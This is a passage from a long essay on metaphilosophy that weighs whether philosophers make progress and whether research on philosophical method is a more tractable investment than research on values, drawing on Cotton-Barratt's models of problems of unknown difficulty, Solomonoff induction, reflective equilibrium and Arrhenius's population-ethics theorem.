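The 2009 and 2020 surveys showed no sign that philosophers were converging on a theory of ethics or of method. People who answered both mostly changed their views very little. The questions about the best methods and about progress were new in 2020, so there are no 2009 answers to compare.

Bourget and Chalmers also asked whether there is any progress in philosophy. About 47 per cent said a little, 42 per cent said a lot, and only 4 per cent said there is none.

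### Whether philosophers make progress without agreeing

Eric Dietrich belongs with the 4 per cent. In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011), he argues that the subject is exactly what it was three thousand years ago, apart from some modern logic and vocabulary. He imagines Aristotle travelling forward in time to a modern university. In a physics lecture Aristotle learns that heavy things don't fall faster than light ones, and in biology that all living things are related, and he faints from shock. But in a metaphysics class he understands what the professor is talking about and points out some mistakes, and in an ethics class he recognises virtue ethics at once.

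The obvious objection is that at least one part of the ethics class should shock Aristotle, since he argued that some people are slaves by nature and everyone now knows slavery is wrong. Dietrich accepts that this change is moral progress but denies that philosophers brought it about. In his view, activists and politicians changed people's minds, and philosophers had to catch up. The philosophers' task was to explain *why* slavery is wrong, and no two of them give the same explanation.

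Dietrich underrates what philosophers did. He allows a few exceptions, such as Mill on the rights of women, but says that philosophers did not start the campaign for animal rights. Yet Jeremy Bentham argued in the 1780s that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, and Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) did a great deal to start the modern movement. Arrhenius's theorem is also a problem for Dietrich. Aristotle could have followed each step, but he couldn't have corrected the professor explaining it, because he had never considered the question. The theorem is about which outcomes are better, so it would be odd for Dietrich to count it as part of the modern logic he has already set aside.

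David Chalmers, who ran the surveys with Bourget, defends a more moderate view in "Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?" (2015). He thinks philosophy has made some progress, for instance in drawing distinctions and in showing that particular theories fail, but much less than the hard sciences have. His main claim is that philosophers as a group have not largely converged on the truth about the big questions. He infers this from the surveys, which show that philosophers have not largely converged on any answers to these questions, true or false.

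Chalmers considers several explanations. Philosophers may hand the questions they settle over to new sciences, leaving only the unsettled ones in philosophy. A philosopher who dislikes an argument's conclusion can usually find a premise to deny, so arguments tend to produce more sophisticated disagreement instead of agreement. Arrhenius's theorem illustrates this. Philosophers agree that they must reject at least one of its conditions, and their disagreement about which one is much better informed. Chalmers also considers whether humans are too unintelligent to answer some of the questions.

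Others reject the idea that disagreement is a failure. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, imagines two large communities of philosophers, both productive, full of argument and lasting as long as one likes. In the first, nearly everyone agrees on the main answers, for example that morality is entirely a matter of maximising pleasure, and they argue only about details. In the second, no answer stays popular for long. Helton thinks the first community has obviously fallen short of the philosophical ideal in some way, though she finds it less obvious why.

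Helton argues that unfamiliarity doesn't always cause dislike, in response to the possible objection that readers dislike this community only because it is unlike their own. Before anyone could build an aeroplane, many scientists longed for human flight even though they regarded it as a fantasy.

Another possible explanation is that readers suspect the community of dogmatism. People who have agreed for centuries about how to live have usually agreed because someone punished dissent or because they never heard a serious alternative. A reader who really believed that these philosophers had considered every objection, and agreed because the answer was right, might well admire them. Helton reports that some philosophers don't share her reaction, so she gives another argument that doesn't depend on it. She argues that it is extremely hard to imagine how even an ideal community could agree on the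 central questions using anything like philosophers' current methods.

She concludes that either agreement in at least some parts of philosophy would be a sign that something had gone wrong, or existing methods are so poor that no amount of careful work with them could produce philosophical knowledge, or both. If the methods are that poor, philosophers are in roughly the position of scientists before modern science.

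If existing methods are that primitive, the case for working on metaphilosophy is even stronger than Dai makes it. But if agreement would be a sign of a defect, he shouldn't hope for a breakthrough that makes everyone agree on how to deliberate about values. Helton leaves room for a compromise, because she doesn't apply her claim to every part of philosophy. Philosophers could agree on which arguments are good and what follows from what while still disagreeing about how to live. That would be enough for checking reasoning, but not for deciding now how large a population to aim for.

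## Whether past effort makes the next step harder

Dai infers from the long history of work on values that the next piece of work there will probably achieve little. But past failure doesn't always make success less likely. A gambler who has thrown a die twenty times without a six has the same chance of a six on the next throw. A man who knows that one of ten keys fits his door, and has tried nine without success, can be certain that the tenth will fit. Whether work on values is like the die, the keys or neither depends on how difficult people could reasonably have thought the subject was before they started.

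### Problems of unknown difficulty

*Prioritising under uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt 2014) presents simple models for problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers, or writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but an accountant could work out roughly what it would cost.

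As a simplification, he treats every problem as having a fixed difficulty D. People solve the problem once they have put that much work into it, and get nothing before then. If they don't know even the order of magnitude of D, it is about as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, where every multiplication by ten covers the same distance, the probability is then even. The scale needs a lower end a and a ceiling b, since otherwise the probabilities wouldn't add up to one. The chance that a further d researcher-years will succeed follows in three steps:

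1. The distance from u to v on this scale is ln(v/u), where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that D lies between u and v is therefore ln(v/u) / ln(b/a).
2. People have already spent z without success, so D must lie between z and b. That range had a probability of ln(b/z) / ln(b/a).
3. The next d researcher-years will succeed if D lies between z and z + d, which had a probability of ln((z+d)/z) / ln(b/a). Dividing this by the probability of the range that remains gives

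ln((z + d)/z) / ln(b/z).

The lower end a cancels out, so we don't need to estimate it. When d is small compared with z, the chance is about d / (z × ln(b/z)), so doubling the past effort roughly halves it.

In an invented example, philosophers have worked 50,000 researcher-years on values and 1,000 on metaphilosophy without solving either. The ceiling for both is 10 million, and a funder can pay for 100 more. For values, the chance of success is ln(50,100/50,000) / ln(10,000,000/50,000) = 0.0020/5.30, or about 0.04 per cent. For metaphilosophy, it is ln(1,100/1,000) / ln(10,000,000/1,000) = 0.0953/9.21, or about 1 per cent, which is about 27 times as high.

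The factor is smaller than 50, the ratio of past effort, because philosophers have ruled out more of the possible levels of difficulty for values, so each remaining level is slightly more probable. Cotton-Barratt also considers a distribution with no ceiling, on which the chance that a small extra effort succeeds is proportional to 1/z. That chance would then be nearly 50 times as high for metaphilosophy.

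These figures make metaphilosophy look better than it should, since publication counts suggest that values have had only two to ten times as much recent academic work as metaphilosophy. The table keeps 50,000 researcher-years for values and changes the figure for metaphilosophy.

| Researcher-years already spent on metaphilosophy (invented) | Chance that 100 more will solve it | Advantage over values |
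|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.03% | 27 times |
| 5,000 | 0.26% | 7 times |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 4 times |
| 25,000 | 0.07% | 1.8 times |

The direction of Dai's inference holds in every row, but a twofold or fourfold advantage is small compared with the other uncertainties. Someone who thought an answer about values would be worth five times as much could reasonably ignore that advantage.

### If there is no solution to find

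So far the calculation assumes that both problems have a solution below the ceiling. Cotton-Barratt's follow-up post, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), multiplies the result by p, the probability that people would succeed by the time they reached the ceiling. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero, so building one is not a good project, however neglected it is.

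Given the figures above, metaphilosophy loses its whole advantage if it is 27 times less likely than values to be solvable, for instance 3 per cent against 81 per cent. Someone could hold this view, but people who doubt that there is a correct philosophical method, such as Leahy and Carlsmith, tend to have similar doubts about ethics. Doubts about both subjects leave the ratio between them roughly unchanged.

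Failure also lowers p. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) describe someone searching the eight drawers of her desk for a letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that the letter is in the desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of the drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has dropped to 33 per cent, but the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 33 per cent, because only one drawer remains.

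The drop in p is larger for values than for metaphilosophy, because people have searched longer for an answer about values. Suppose each problem began with an even chance of being soluble, and that the possible difficulties ran from one researcher-year to 10 million. The chance would fall to 25 per cent for values after 50,000 researcher-years without success, but only to 36 per cent for metaphilosophy after 1,000. Metaphilosophy's lead would then grow from a factor of 27 to about 40. So anyone who thinks metaphilosophy is much less likely to be soluble than values needs some reason other than the record of failure.

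Cotton-Barratt can rule out the difficulties up to z only if people would have recognised success. The woman will recognise the letter when she sees it, but philosophers may already have the correct theory of ethics without knowing it. The time they have spent producing theories would then be a poor guide to how long they will take to identify the right one.

### Why the scale matters

In Falk and colleagues' example, someone searching drawers for a letter becomes more hopeful about each successive drawer, while in Cotton-Barratt's model each successive researcher-year is less promising. They differ because the drawers in the example all take the same time to search, whereas on the model's logarithmic scale it is as if each drawer took ten times as long as the one before. Even if the next drawer is more likely to contain the letter, the searcher is then less likely to find it in the next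 hour.

If difficulty were spread evenly on an ordinary scale, the chance of solving the problem with another d researcher-years would be d/(b − z). This would be about 0.001 per cent for both subjects, with values very slightly ahead, so Dai's inference would fail completely. But an even spread on this scale is a strange way to represent ignorance, because a person who accepted it would have been 90 per cent sure, before anyone began, that the problem would take more than a million researcher-years.

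Mathematics offers a partial test. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) records how long conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia remained open, and reports that the data fit a half-life of 117 years. An open conjecture therefore has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being settled in any given year, however old it is. This looks like the gambler's die, but there are far more mathematicians now than in the nineteenth century. If the chance per year has stayed the same, the chance per researcher-year has probably fallen, roughly as the logarithmic model predicts.

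AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the data. For example, people may forget quickly settled conjectures, and Wikipedia's editors can list only the ones people remember. Researcher-years also aren't all alike. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometrical conjecture that had been open since 1946. Eighty years of failure by human mathematicians were a poor guide to what AI could do.

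### Partial results and new questions

Philosophers can produce valuable results before they solve a whole subject. Arrhenius's theorem is valuable, for example, although population ethics remains unsettled. But allowing for partial results changes the comparison less than one might expect. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt treats a field as many problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and is not strongly linked to how useful their solutions would be. If researchers solve the easier problems first, each doubling of the total effort produces about the same benefit. A hundred researcher-years would add 10 per cent to the effort on metaphilosophy and 0.2 per cent to the effort on values, so metaphilosophy would still yield almost 50 times as much if the two fields contained similar problems.

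There is some evidence for this pattern in science. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that scientists were making first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt expects the pattern to break down in very young fields, where returns may be higher. He mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors in new fields grew with the square root of the number of all contributors. A new field would then have to quadruple in size to double its first-rate contributors, though nobody knows how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

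This reasoning suits academic metaphilosophy better than Dai's own project. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next, and solving metaphilosophy would be such a discovery. It may also be impossible to make soon, since Dai expects the work to take decades. If it needs at least 20,000 researcher-years, the next 100 researcher-years have no chance of completing it, and the 1 per cent in the example is wrong.

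Those 100 researcher-years could still bring the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt calculates the gain as 100/R years, where R is the number of people working on the problem in the year it is solved. With 500 people, that is about ten weeks. By this measure, a field's future size matters more than its past. Ten weeks could be worth a lot if a solution would bring benefits every year. Dai mainly wants a solution before people hand important decisions to advanced AI, and ten weeks would help with that only if the solution would otherwise arrive slightly too late.

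Earlier work can also make later work easier. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short post on a forum about progress, accepts that ideas become harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them, and that over the long run this improvement has generally outweighed the added difficulty. Arrhenius could prove his theorem about the repugnant conclusion only because Parfit had described it. The philosophy of values, as the older subject, has the advantage here, but metaphilosophers can also use its earlier work, since every argument in the history of ethics is an example of the reasoning they want to understand.

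Some of the failed work on values may be worth repeating. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) studies a problem-solver who can spend resources to think of new approaches, without knowing which are valid or whether the problem is easy or hard. When she fails, she can't tell whether she chose a bad approach or has a hard problem. Wu proves that a solver who knows the difficulty should never return to an abandoned approach, but that one who doesn't know it should alternate between trying new approaches and going back to old ones.

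An invented case shows why. Each approach has a 50 per cent chance of being valid, and the problem has a 50 per cent chance of being easy. A year's work on a valid approach succeeds half the time if the problem is easy and one time in ten if it is hard. After a year without success, the solver should lower the probability that her approach is valid from 50 to 41 per cent. If she then spends a year on another approach and fails again, she has more reason to think the problem is hard. Her first failure is then weaker evidence against the first approach, and the probability that it is valid rises to 42 per cent.

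Moral philosophers have already revived one neglected approach, virtue ethics. Few English-speaking philosophers defended it in the first half of the twentieth century, but it now has at least as much support as either of its main rivals. It is unclear whether the revival brought them closer to the truth, but a subject isn't exhausted just because people have tried each obvious approach once.

An old subject can also contain a new question with a small z, and Benson-Tilsen says the question of what values are is one. If people had spent only 200 researcher-years on it, and the ceiling were still 10 million, another 100 would have a 3.7 per cent chance of answering it, compared with 1 per cent for metaphilosophy.

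This move is easy to abuse, because anyone can describe a question so narrowly that nobody has worked on it. By the same formula, a question with a single researcher-year behind it would have a 29 per cent chance of being solved in the next 100 researcher-years, which is absurdly high for most deep questions in philosophy. The estimate is wrong because it leaves out work on neighbouring questions. If there were an easy account of what values are, some of the many people who studied desire, motivation and action would probably have found it. How much of their work should count towards z is a matter of judgement, and the comparison between Benson-Tilsen's question and Dai's depends heavily on it.

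### When neglect is a bad sign

Researchers may have left a subject alone because they could see that it was hopeless. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle, that is, to construct a square of the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that squaring the circle is impossible. Someone who took up the problem in 1800 because few able mathematicians were working on it would have wasted his time.

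Population ethics is an example on the other side. Before the late 1960s very few philosophers wrote about how to compare populations of different sizes. Within a few decades of starting, they had found the repugnant conclusion and proved theorems about it. Philosophers had neglected the subject mostly because they hadn't noticed the problem.

Neglect would have to be a very strong sign of hopelessness to cancel a 27-fold advantage. If neglect is three times as common among hopeless subjects as among tractable ones, someone who gave metaphilosophy an even chance of being tractable should lower that to one in four, which only halves its advantage. To remove the advantage, neglect would have to be more than fifty times as common among hopeless subjects. The ratio can't be that high if even one tractable subject in thirty is neglected. But if the true advantage is closer to twofold, a ratio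 of three would remove most or all of it.

The reasons people stayed away from metaphilosophy matter most. Leahy looked into it and turned back, which is stronger evidence against it than the fact that Dai's four acquaintances never tried. Another explanation is that academics have careers to consider. A doctoral student needs to finish a thesis within a few years, so a general theory of philosophical reasoning is a poor choice of topic even if somebody could eventually produce one.

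The number of failed attempts is also hard to know. A philosopher who spends five years looking for a general theory of method and finds nothing will probably publish on something else. If many have done this, z for metaphilosophy is larger than we would estimate from its publications. Raising z from 1,000 to 5,000 researcher-years cuts the advantage from 27 to 7, so a funder would learn a lot by asking older philosophers what they had tried and abandoned.

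### Evidence from industry

In economics, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much research it takes to keep an industry advancing. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so if growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, their productivity must have fallen. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. It found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It also reports declines in research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

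*Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves every 13 years. It also describes the "burden of knowledge" explanation, that researchers need a longer education before they can add anything because their predecessors discovered so much. This plausibly applies to philosophy. A newcomer to population ethics has to learn a technical literature that didn't exist in 1970, while a newcomer to metaphilosophy has less to read before reaching the limits of the field.

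Others dispute both the measure and the explanation. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the work by Bloom and colleagues, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Doubling a chip from one million components to two million adds a thousand times as many components as doubling it from one thousand to two thousand. Measured by components added, each researcher now achieves far more than before.

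In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that firms obtain more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that the relation between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has been fairly steady. The decline was in the growth that remained after accounting for patents. In the 2025 version of the paper, they also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

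Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can patent smaller advances or patent them more readily. Still, these results cast doubt on whether slower economic growth shows that researchers are running out of ideas. The figures for computer chips are more reliable, because engineers can count components.

Philosophy has no measure of progress like the number of components on a chip. Philosophers publish more each year, but counting papers is at best like counting patents, and nobody knows how many papers amount to a doubling of understanding. Bloom and colleagues also compared industries with their own past. This gives some support to the claim that progress on values is harder now than it was a century ago, but not to the claim that it is harder than progress on metaphilosophy, which might have been very difficult from the beginning. And chip companies kept hiring researchers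 despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity, because another doubling was still worth the cost.

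## Whether a better method would solve other philosophical problems

If solving metaphilosophy would make every other philosophical problem easier, it could be the better subject to work on even if it were no more tractable than values. Dai's evidence that it would make them easier is mostly historical. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he argues that philosophers stopped tackling scientific problems one by one and worked on a method for science instead. They did the same for mathematics by developing logic, and for practical choices by developing decision theory.

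In 2026 Dai asked for a theory of philosophy comparable to Solomonoff induction, or to logic and set theory in mathematics. He thinks mathematics and science progress faster than philosophy because people understand the nature of those subjects better. History only partly supports him, since mathematicians and scientists had many of their greatest successes before anyone wrote down these theories.

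### Logic and mathematics

Logicians state exact rules for when one statement follows from others. Set theorists add a short list of axioms about collections, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Both subjects took their modern form between about 1880 and 1930.

The calculus is a case where the exact account came late. Newton and Leibniz invented it in the seventeenth century with a method that seemed to contradict itself. To find how fast x² grows, a mathematician increased x by a tiny amount o and worked out

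((x + o)² − x²) / o = 2x + o.

He then dropped the last o and gave the answer as 2x. But o couldn't be zero, because he had just divided by it, and if it wasn't zero, 2x was slightly wrong. The philosopher George Berkeley published this objection in 1734. Berkeley was right, but mathematicians went on using the calculus for another century and predicted the movements of the moon and planets with great success. Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass removed the contradiction in the nineteenth century by defining limits exactly.

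Logic made more difference to a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. He asked for a procedure that could determine, for any equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, whether it has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians who failed to find one couldn't show that none existed, because nobody had defined exactly what counts as a procedure. Mathematicians might still be looking if logicians hadn't supplied that definition in the 1930s. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists.

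Logic has also made some proofs easier to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. After years of work, the referees said they were only 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof in formal logic, and by 2014 computers had checked every step.

A theory of philosophical reasoning that helped people give up hopeless questions and catch bad arguments would achieve a good part of what Dai wants, even if it didn't help philosophers find new answers any faster.

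### Solomonoff induction and science

According to Arbital's introductory dialogue *Solomonoff induction*, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented the theory in the 1960s. His predictor starts from the universal prior, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and updates on each new digit in a sequence. Some of the hypotheses involve chance.

In a version with only two hypotheses, a machine prints zeros and ones. An observer gives a weight of 1 per cent to the hypothesis that it always prints zero, and 99 per cent to the hypothesis that it tosses a fair coin. After ten zeros, the hypotheses have scores of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and 0.99 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.00097. The observer should now be 91 per cent confident that the machine always prints zero, and 96 per cent confident that the next digit will be zero.

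Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why such a mixture predicts well. Let w be the starting weight of some rival predictor in the mixture. The mixture always gives the digits that actually appear at least w times the probability that the rival gave them. If a predictor pays a penalty of log₂(1/p) whenever it gave a probability of p to what happened, it follows that

mixture's total penalty ≤ rival's total penalty + log₂(1/w).

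If a rival has a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture's extra penalty is never more than about 10, even after a billion digits. So if any computable method would predict the digits well, the mixture will eventually do almost as well.

Unfortunately, nobody can run it, and Hilary Putnam published the basic argument for why in 1963. For any program that predicts binary digits, we can build a sequence one digit at a time. If the program gives a one more than a 50 per cent chance of coming next, the next digit is a zero, and otherwise it is a one. The program receives each digit before predicting the next. A computer could easily produce this sequence, but the program never gives the right digit more than a 50 per cent chance. So every program fails to learn some pattern that another program could produce.

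Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by relaxing what counts as computable, but Sterkenburg shows that a similar argument defeats their version too. People can approximate its predictions, but they lose the guarantee of success on every pattern if they use a definite rule for when to stop. He concludes that a universal method of prediction is impossible. He also doubts that the theory justifies scientists' preference for simple hypotheses, because the guarantee doesn't depend on giving those hypotheses more weight.

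Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, are more favourable and defend Solomonoff's theory as a formal account of inductive reasoning. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a LessWrong post, asks how the theory applies to people, whose experience doesn't arrive as a string of symbols. Even if Rathmanner and Hutter are right, the theory can't have caused the success of physics from Newton to Einstein, since Solomonoff published it in 1964, and working scientists hardly ever use it. It is therefore a precedent for describing a kind of reasoning, but not for speeding it up.

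Less ambitious work on method has helped scientists much more. In the 1920s and 1930s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that experimenters should assign treatments at random, so that the groups don't differ in some way that nobody noticed. He had no theory of all scientific reasoning, and British doctors didn't need one to use his idea when they tested streptomycin on tuberculosis. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who didn't receive it.

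### Williamson's view and Dai's reply

Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy suggests that philosophers should expect help of Fisher's kind. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an April 2026 post, describes his view. He holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Theoretical physics might even be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. In his view, thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, add to philosophical knowledge a little at a time.

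Williamson usually defends this by arguing that a supposed difference between philosophy and the sciences either misdescribes one of them or is minor. For instance, if someone objects that philosophers work in armchairs, he can answer that mathematicians do too.

On this view there may be no special philosophical method to discover. Philosophers can still improve their methods. *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), the abstract of a talk, summarises Williamson's advice, which is to prefer precision to profundity, build formal models where possible, and respect what other disciplines have found. The speaker accepts this as one fruitful way to do philosophy but disputes parts of Williamson's case.

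Dai replied to the post by asking why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well than that of mathematics or natural science. The post's author thought, without much confidence, that Dai was more likely to be right than Williamson.

Williamson could answer that most sciences have no formal theory of their own methods. Historians and geologists reason well without one, and Solomonoff induction doesn't describe in any useful detail how a geologist decides what carved a valley. Logic also applies to philosophy as much as to mathematics, so anyone can check that Arrhenius's four conditions on populations are inconsistent. Philosophers have no formal rule for choosing which condition to reject, but mathematicians have no such rule for choosing axioms either.

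For example, the axiom of choice is, roughly, the claim that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used this harmless-sounding axiom to prove that a solid ball can be divided into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Most mathematicians accepted this result and kept the axiom because it was so useful. Philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion reason in much the same way.

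The comparison also shows why the missing rule matters more in philosophy. Mathematicians who distrust the axiom can mark the theorems that depend on it and prove others without it, while their colleagues keep using it. People who have to decide how large a population to aim for can't act on both answers. A commenter on the post added that mathematicians and physicists can fix their definitions and move on, while philosophers have to question the concepts they are using. Another commenter thought that philosophers get stuck in wrong answers more easily, because their contradictions are harder to spot and experience seldom corrects them. Williamson could accept all this as a difference of degree, but philosophers would still have more to gain than mathematicians from understanding how to choose their starting points.

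### The problem of the criterion

Anyone looking for a better method faces an old difficulty. Descartes compared a person's beliefs to a barrel of apples, some rotten, and proposed to tip them all out and put back only the good ones. Roderick Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, asked how we could sort them. To pick out the good apples, we seem to need a way of telling good from bad. But to know that our way of telling works, we seem to need some apples we already know to be good.

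Chisholm put this as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know something? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* sets out the three responses he considered. Sceptics say that answering either question requires first answering the other, so nobody can answer either. Methodists begin with a criterion of knowledge. An empiricist, for example, might begin with the rule that all knowledge comes from the senses, and reject any belief that fails it. Particularists begin with particular cases of knowledge. G. E. Moore held that he knew he had hands, and that any theory that implied otherwise must be wrong.

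A methodist should study philosophical method first, because she can't trust any answer about population ethics until she has a test for good answers. A particularist should begin with questions like whether slavery is wrong, collect the answers she is most sure of, and look for what the successful arguments have in common. She will need metaphilosophy later to extend what she has learned to harder cases.

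Chisholm was a particularist, though he admitted that he couldn't defend this without assuming what he wanted to prove. He objected mainly that methodism's choice of criterion is arbitrary. If the empiricist has no examples of knowledge to compare her rule with, she seems to have no reason to prefer it to the rule that all knowledge comes from dreams.

Hegel made a related objection in the early nineteenth century. Kant wanted to examine the human capacity for knowledge before relying on it in metaphysics. Hegel answered that people can examine this capacity only by using it, and compared Kant to a man who refuses to enter the water until he has learned to swim.

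Hegel's objection is strong against anyone who would suspend all other philosophy until metaphilosophers finish, but weak against Dai, who thinks people already know how to do philosophy, only very slowly. Metaphilosophers could study how people do philosophy, much as a coach films swimmers to work out why some are faster, though they would need examples of philosophy to study.

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* doubted that people could solve metaphilosophy before solving many particular problems. The commenter thought the most hopeful route was for some community to make great progress on many problems and then notice a few "generators", general moves that produce many of the solutions. One such move might be translating problems into a few standard forms. The community would also need reasons to expect the moves to work on new problems.

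Dai answered that a whole class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, someone who understands decision theory could program an AI to make a complicated decision that she couldn't make herself. This is true, but people arrived at decision theory by working on particular problems. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how two gamblers should divide the stakes of an unfinished game, and their solution used what we now call expected value, long before there was a general theory.

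### From induction to justice

People can also start with neither method nor cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* lists coherentism as one response to Chisholm's problem. Coherentists adjust their criteria and their particular beliefs to fit each other, as people do in reflective equilibrium.

The history of reflective equilibrium gives Dai some support. Nelson Goodman described the procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) while trying to understand induction. People test a rule of inference by looking at the particular inferences it allows, and test an inference by asking whether it follows an acceptable rule. When the two conflict, they change whichever they are less willing to keep. Goodman thought this was the only justification either could have.

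He also showed why a formal rule isn't enough. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a rule of expecting more of the same supports two incompatible predictions about emeralds first dug up in 2101. Solomonoff induction has a similar difficulty, because its weights depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. As Sterkenburg points out, the choice of language can make an enormous difference to the probability of a particular sequence. In a language with a basic word for "grue", the grue hypothesis would be simpler than the green one.

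John Rawls introduced the name "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and credited Goodman with a similar account of logic and induction. Rawls asked which principles of justice fit our most confident judgements, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and allowed the principles and judgements to correct each other. He had published a related procedure for ethics in 1951, so he didn't simply borrow the idea from Goodman. But both found much the same method useful for quite different problems, so methods can carry over from one part of philosophy to another.

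Goodman developed reflective equilibrium while working on induction, and Rawls while working on justice. A philosopher who follows their example would work on a particular problem and write down what she learned about reasoning. The method also hasn't brought much agreement. Moral philosophers have used it for half a century and are still divided roughly equally among three theories of right action.

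### What reflective equilibrium settles about populations

The conflict behind the repugnant conclusion shows why two people can use the same method and still disagree. Arrhenius proved that four plausible conditions on populations can't all be true. Suppose a woman and a man each find all four convincing, but to different degrees. The table shows their confidence in each condition, using invented weights.

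| Condition | Her weight | His weight |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance: an equal population is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off | 10 | 10 |
| Inequality aversion: if enough people are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to live at a level in between | 8 | 8 |
| Quality: some very well-off population is at least as good as any number of barely worthwhile lives | 6 | 4 |
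| Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding worthwhile lives is never worse | 5 | 7 |

If each gives up the condition they weight least, she rejects dominance addition, and he rejects quality and accepts the repugnant conclusion. Each then has a consistent view.

The method has shown that neither of them can keep all four conditions, and it can also show each of them the implications of their choice. If she gives up dominance addition, she has to say that a change can make things worse even though everyone who already exists gains and the new people have lives worth living. If she finds this harder to believe than she expected, she can give dominance addition more weight and think again. But if both have looked carefully at the implications and still disagree, the method can't help them further. *Methodology in epistemology* (Greco 2021) makes a similar point about the theory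 of knowledge, where organising sound intuitions correctly doesn't guarantee insight.

Research on method could help by changing the weights. People have very little feel for large numbers. A million seconds is less than twelve days and a billion is almost 32 years, but most people would guess that the two are much closer. Perhaps people reject the repugnant conclusion partly because they can't imagine how many lives it involves. If metaphilosophers showed that judgements about enormous populations deserve less trust, the woman should reduce her weights for quality and for inequality aversion, which also relies on large numbers.

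She will change her mind if the reduction is more than one sixth, since 6 × 5/6 = 5. If it is a quarter, quality falls to 4.5 and inequality aversion to 6, while dominance addition stays at 5. She then gives up quality, as the man already does. A result about method would have produced agreement on one of the hardest problems in ethics, which is what Dai hopes for.

It would be hard to find out how large the reduction should be, though. Psychologists can measure how badly people misjudge a billion seconds because they know the right answer, but they have no right answers about enormous populations to compare with people's judgements. This is Chisholm's problem again, and here it affects a real decision. Researchers would have to assume that people make similar mistakes in both cases, or trust some moral judgements in order to test the rest.

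### An attempt to describe philosophical reasoning

Thane Ruthenis won a prize in AI Impacts' 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy for *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which offers a definition of philosophical reasoning precise enough to criticise. He argues that philosophers look for concepts that divide a confusing subject into parts to study separately. When they succeed, the subject often leaves philosophy, as physics, economics and psychology did.

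Ruthenis states the idea in terms of probability. Let the L's be the details of some subject, and let H be a proposed set of concepts for describing it. H is a good set if, for every detail Lᵢ,

P(Lᵢ | H and all the other details) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H).

Once we know H, the other details add almost no information about Lᵢ. If half the coins in a bag land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, and someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets heads, the chance of heads on its next toss rises from 50 to 82 per cent. But if she already knew that the coin favours heads, the chance was 90 per cent before the first toss and still is, because the type of coin is the concept that makes the tosses independent.

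The concepts also have to work for other examples of the same subject. Ruthenis mentions phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. Since some metals gain weight when they burn, chemists had to say that phlogiston sometimes had negative weight. They were fitting the concept to each experiment separately, and it didn't help them predict the next one.

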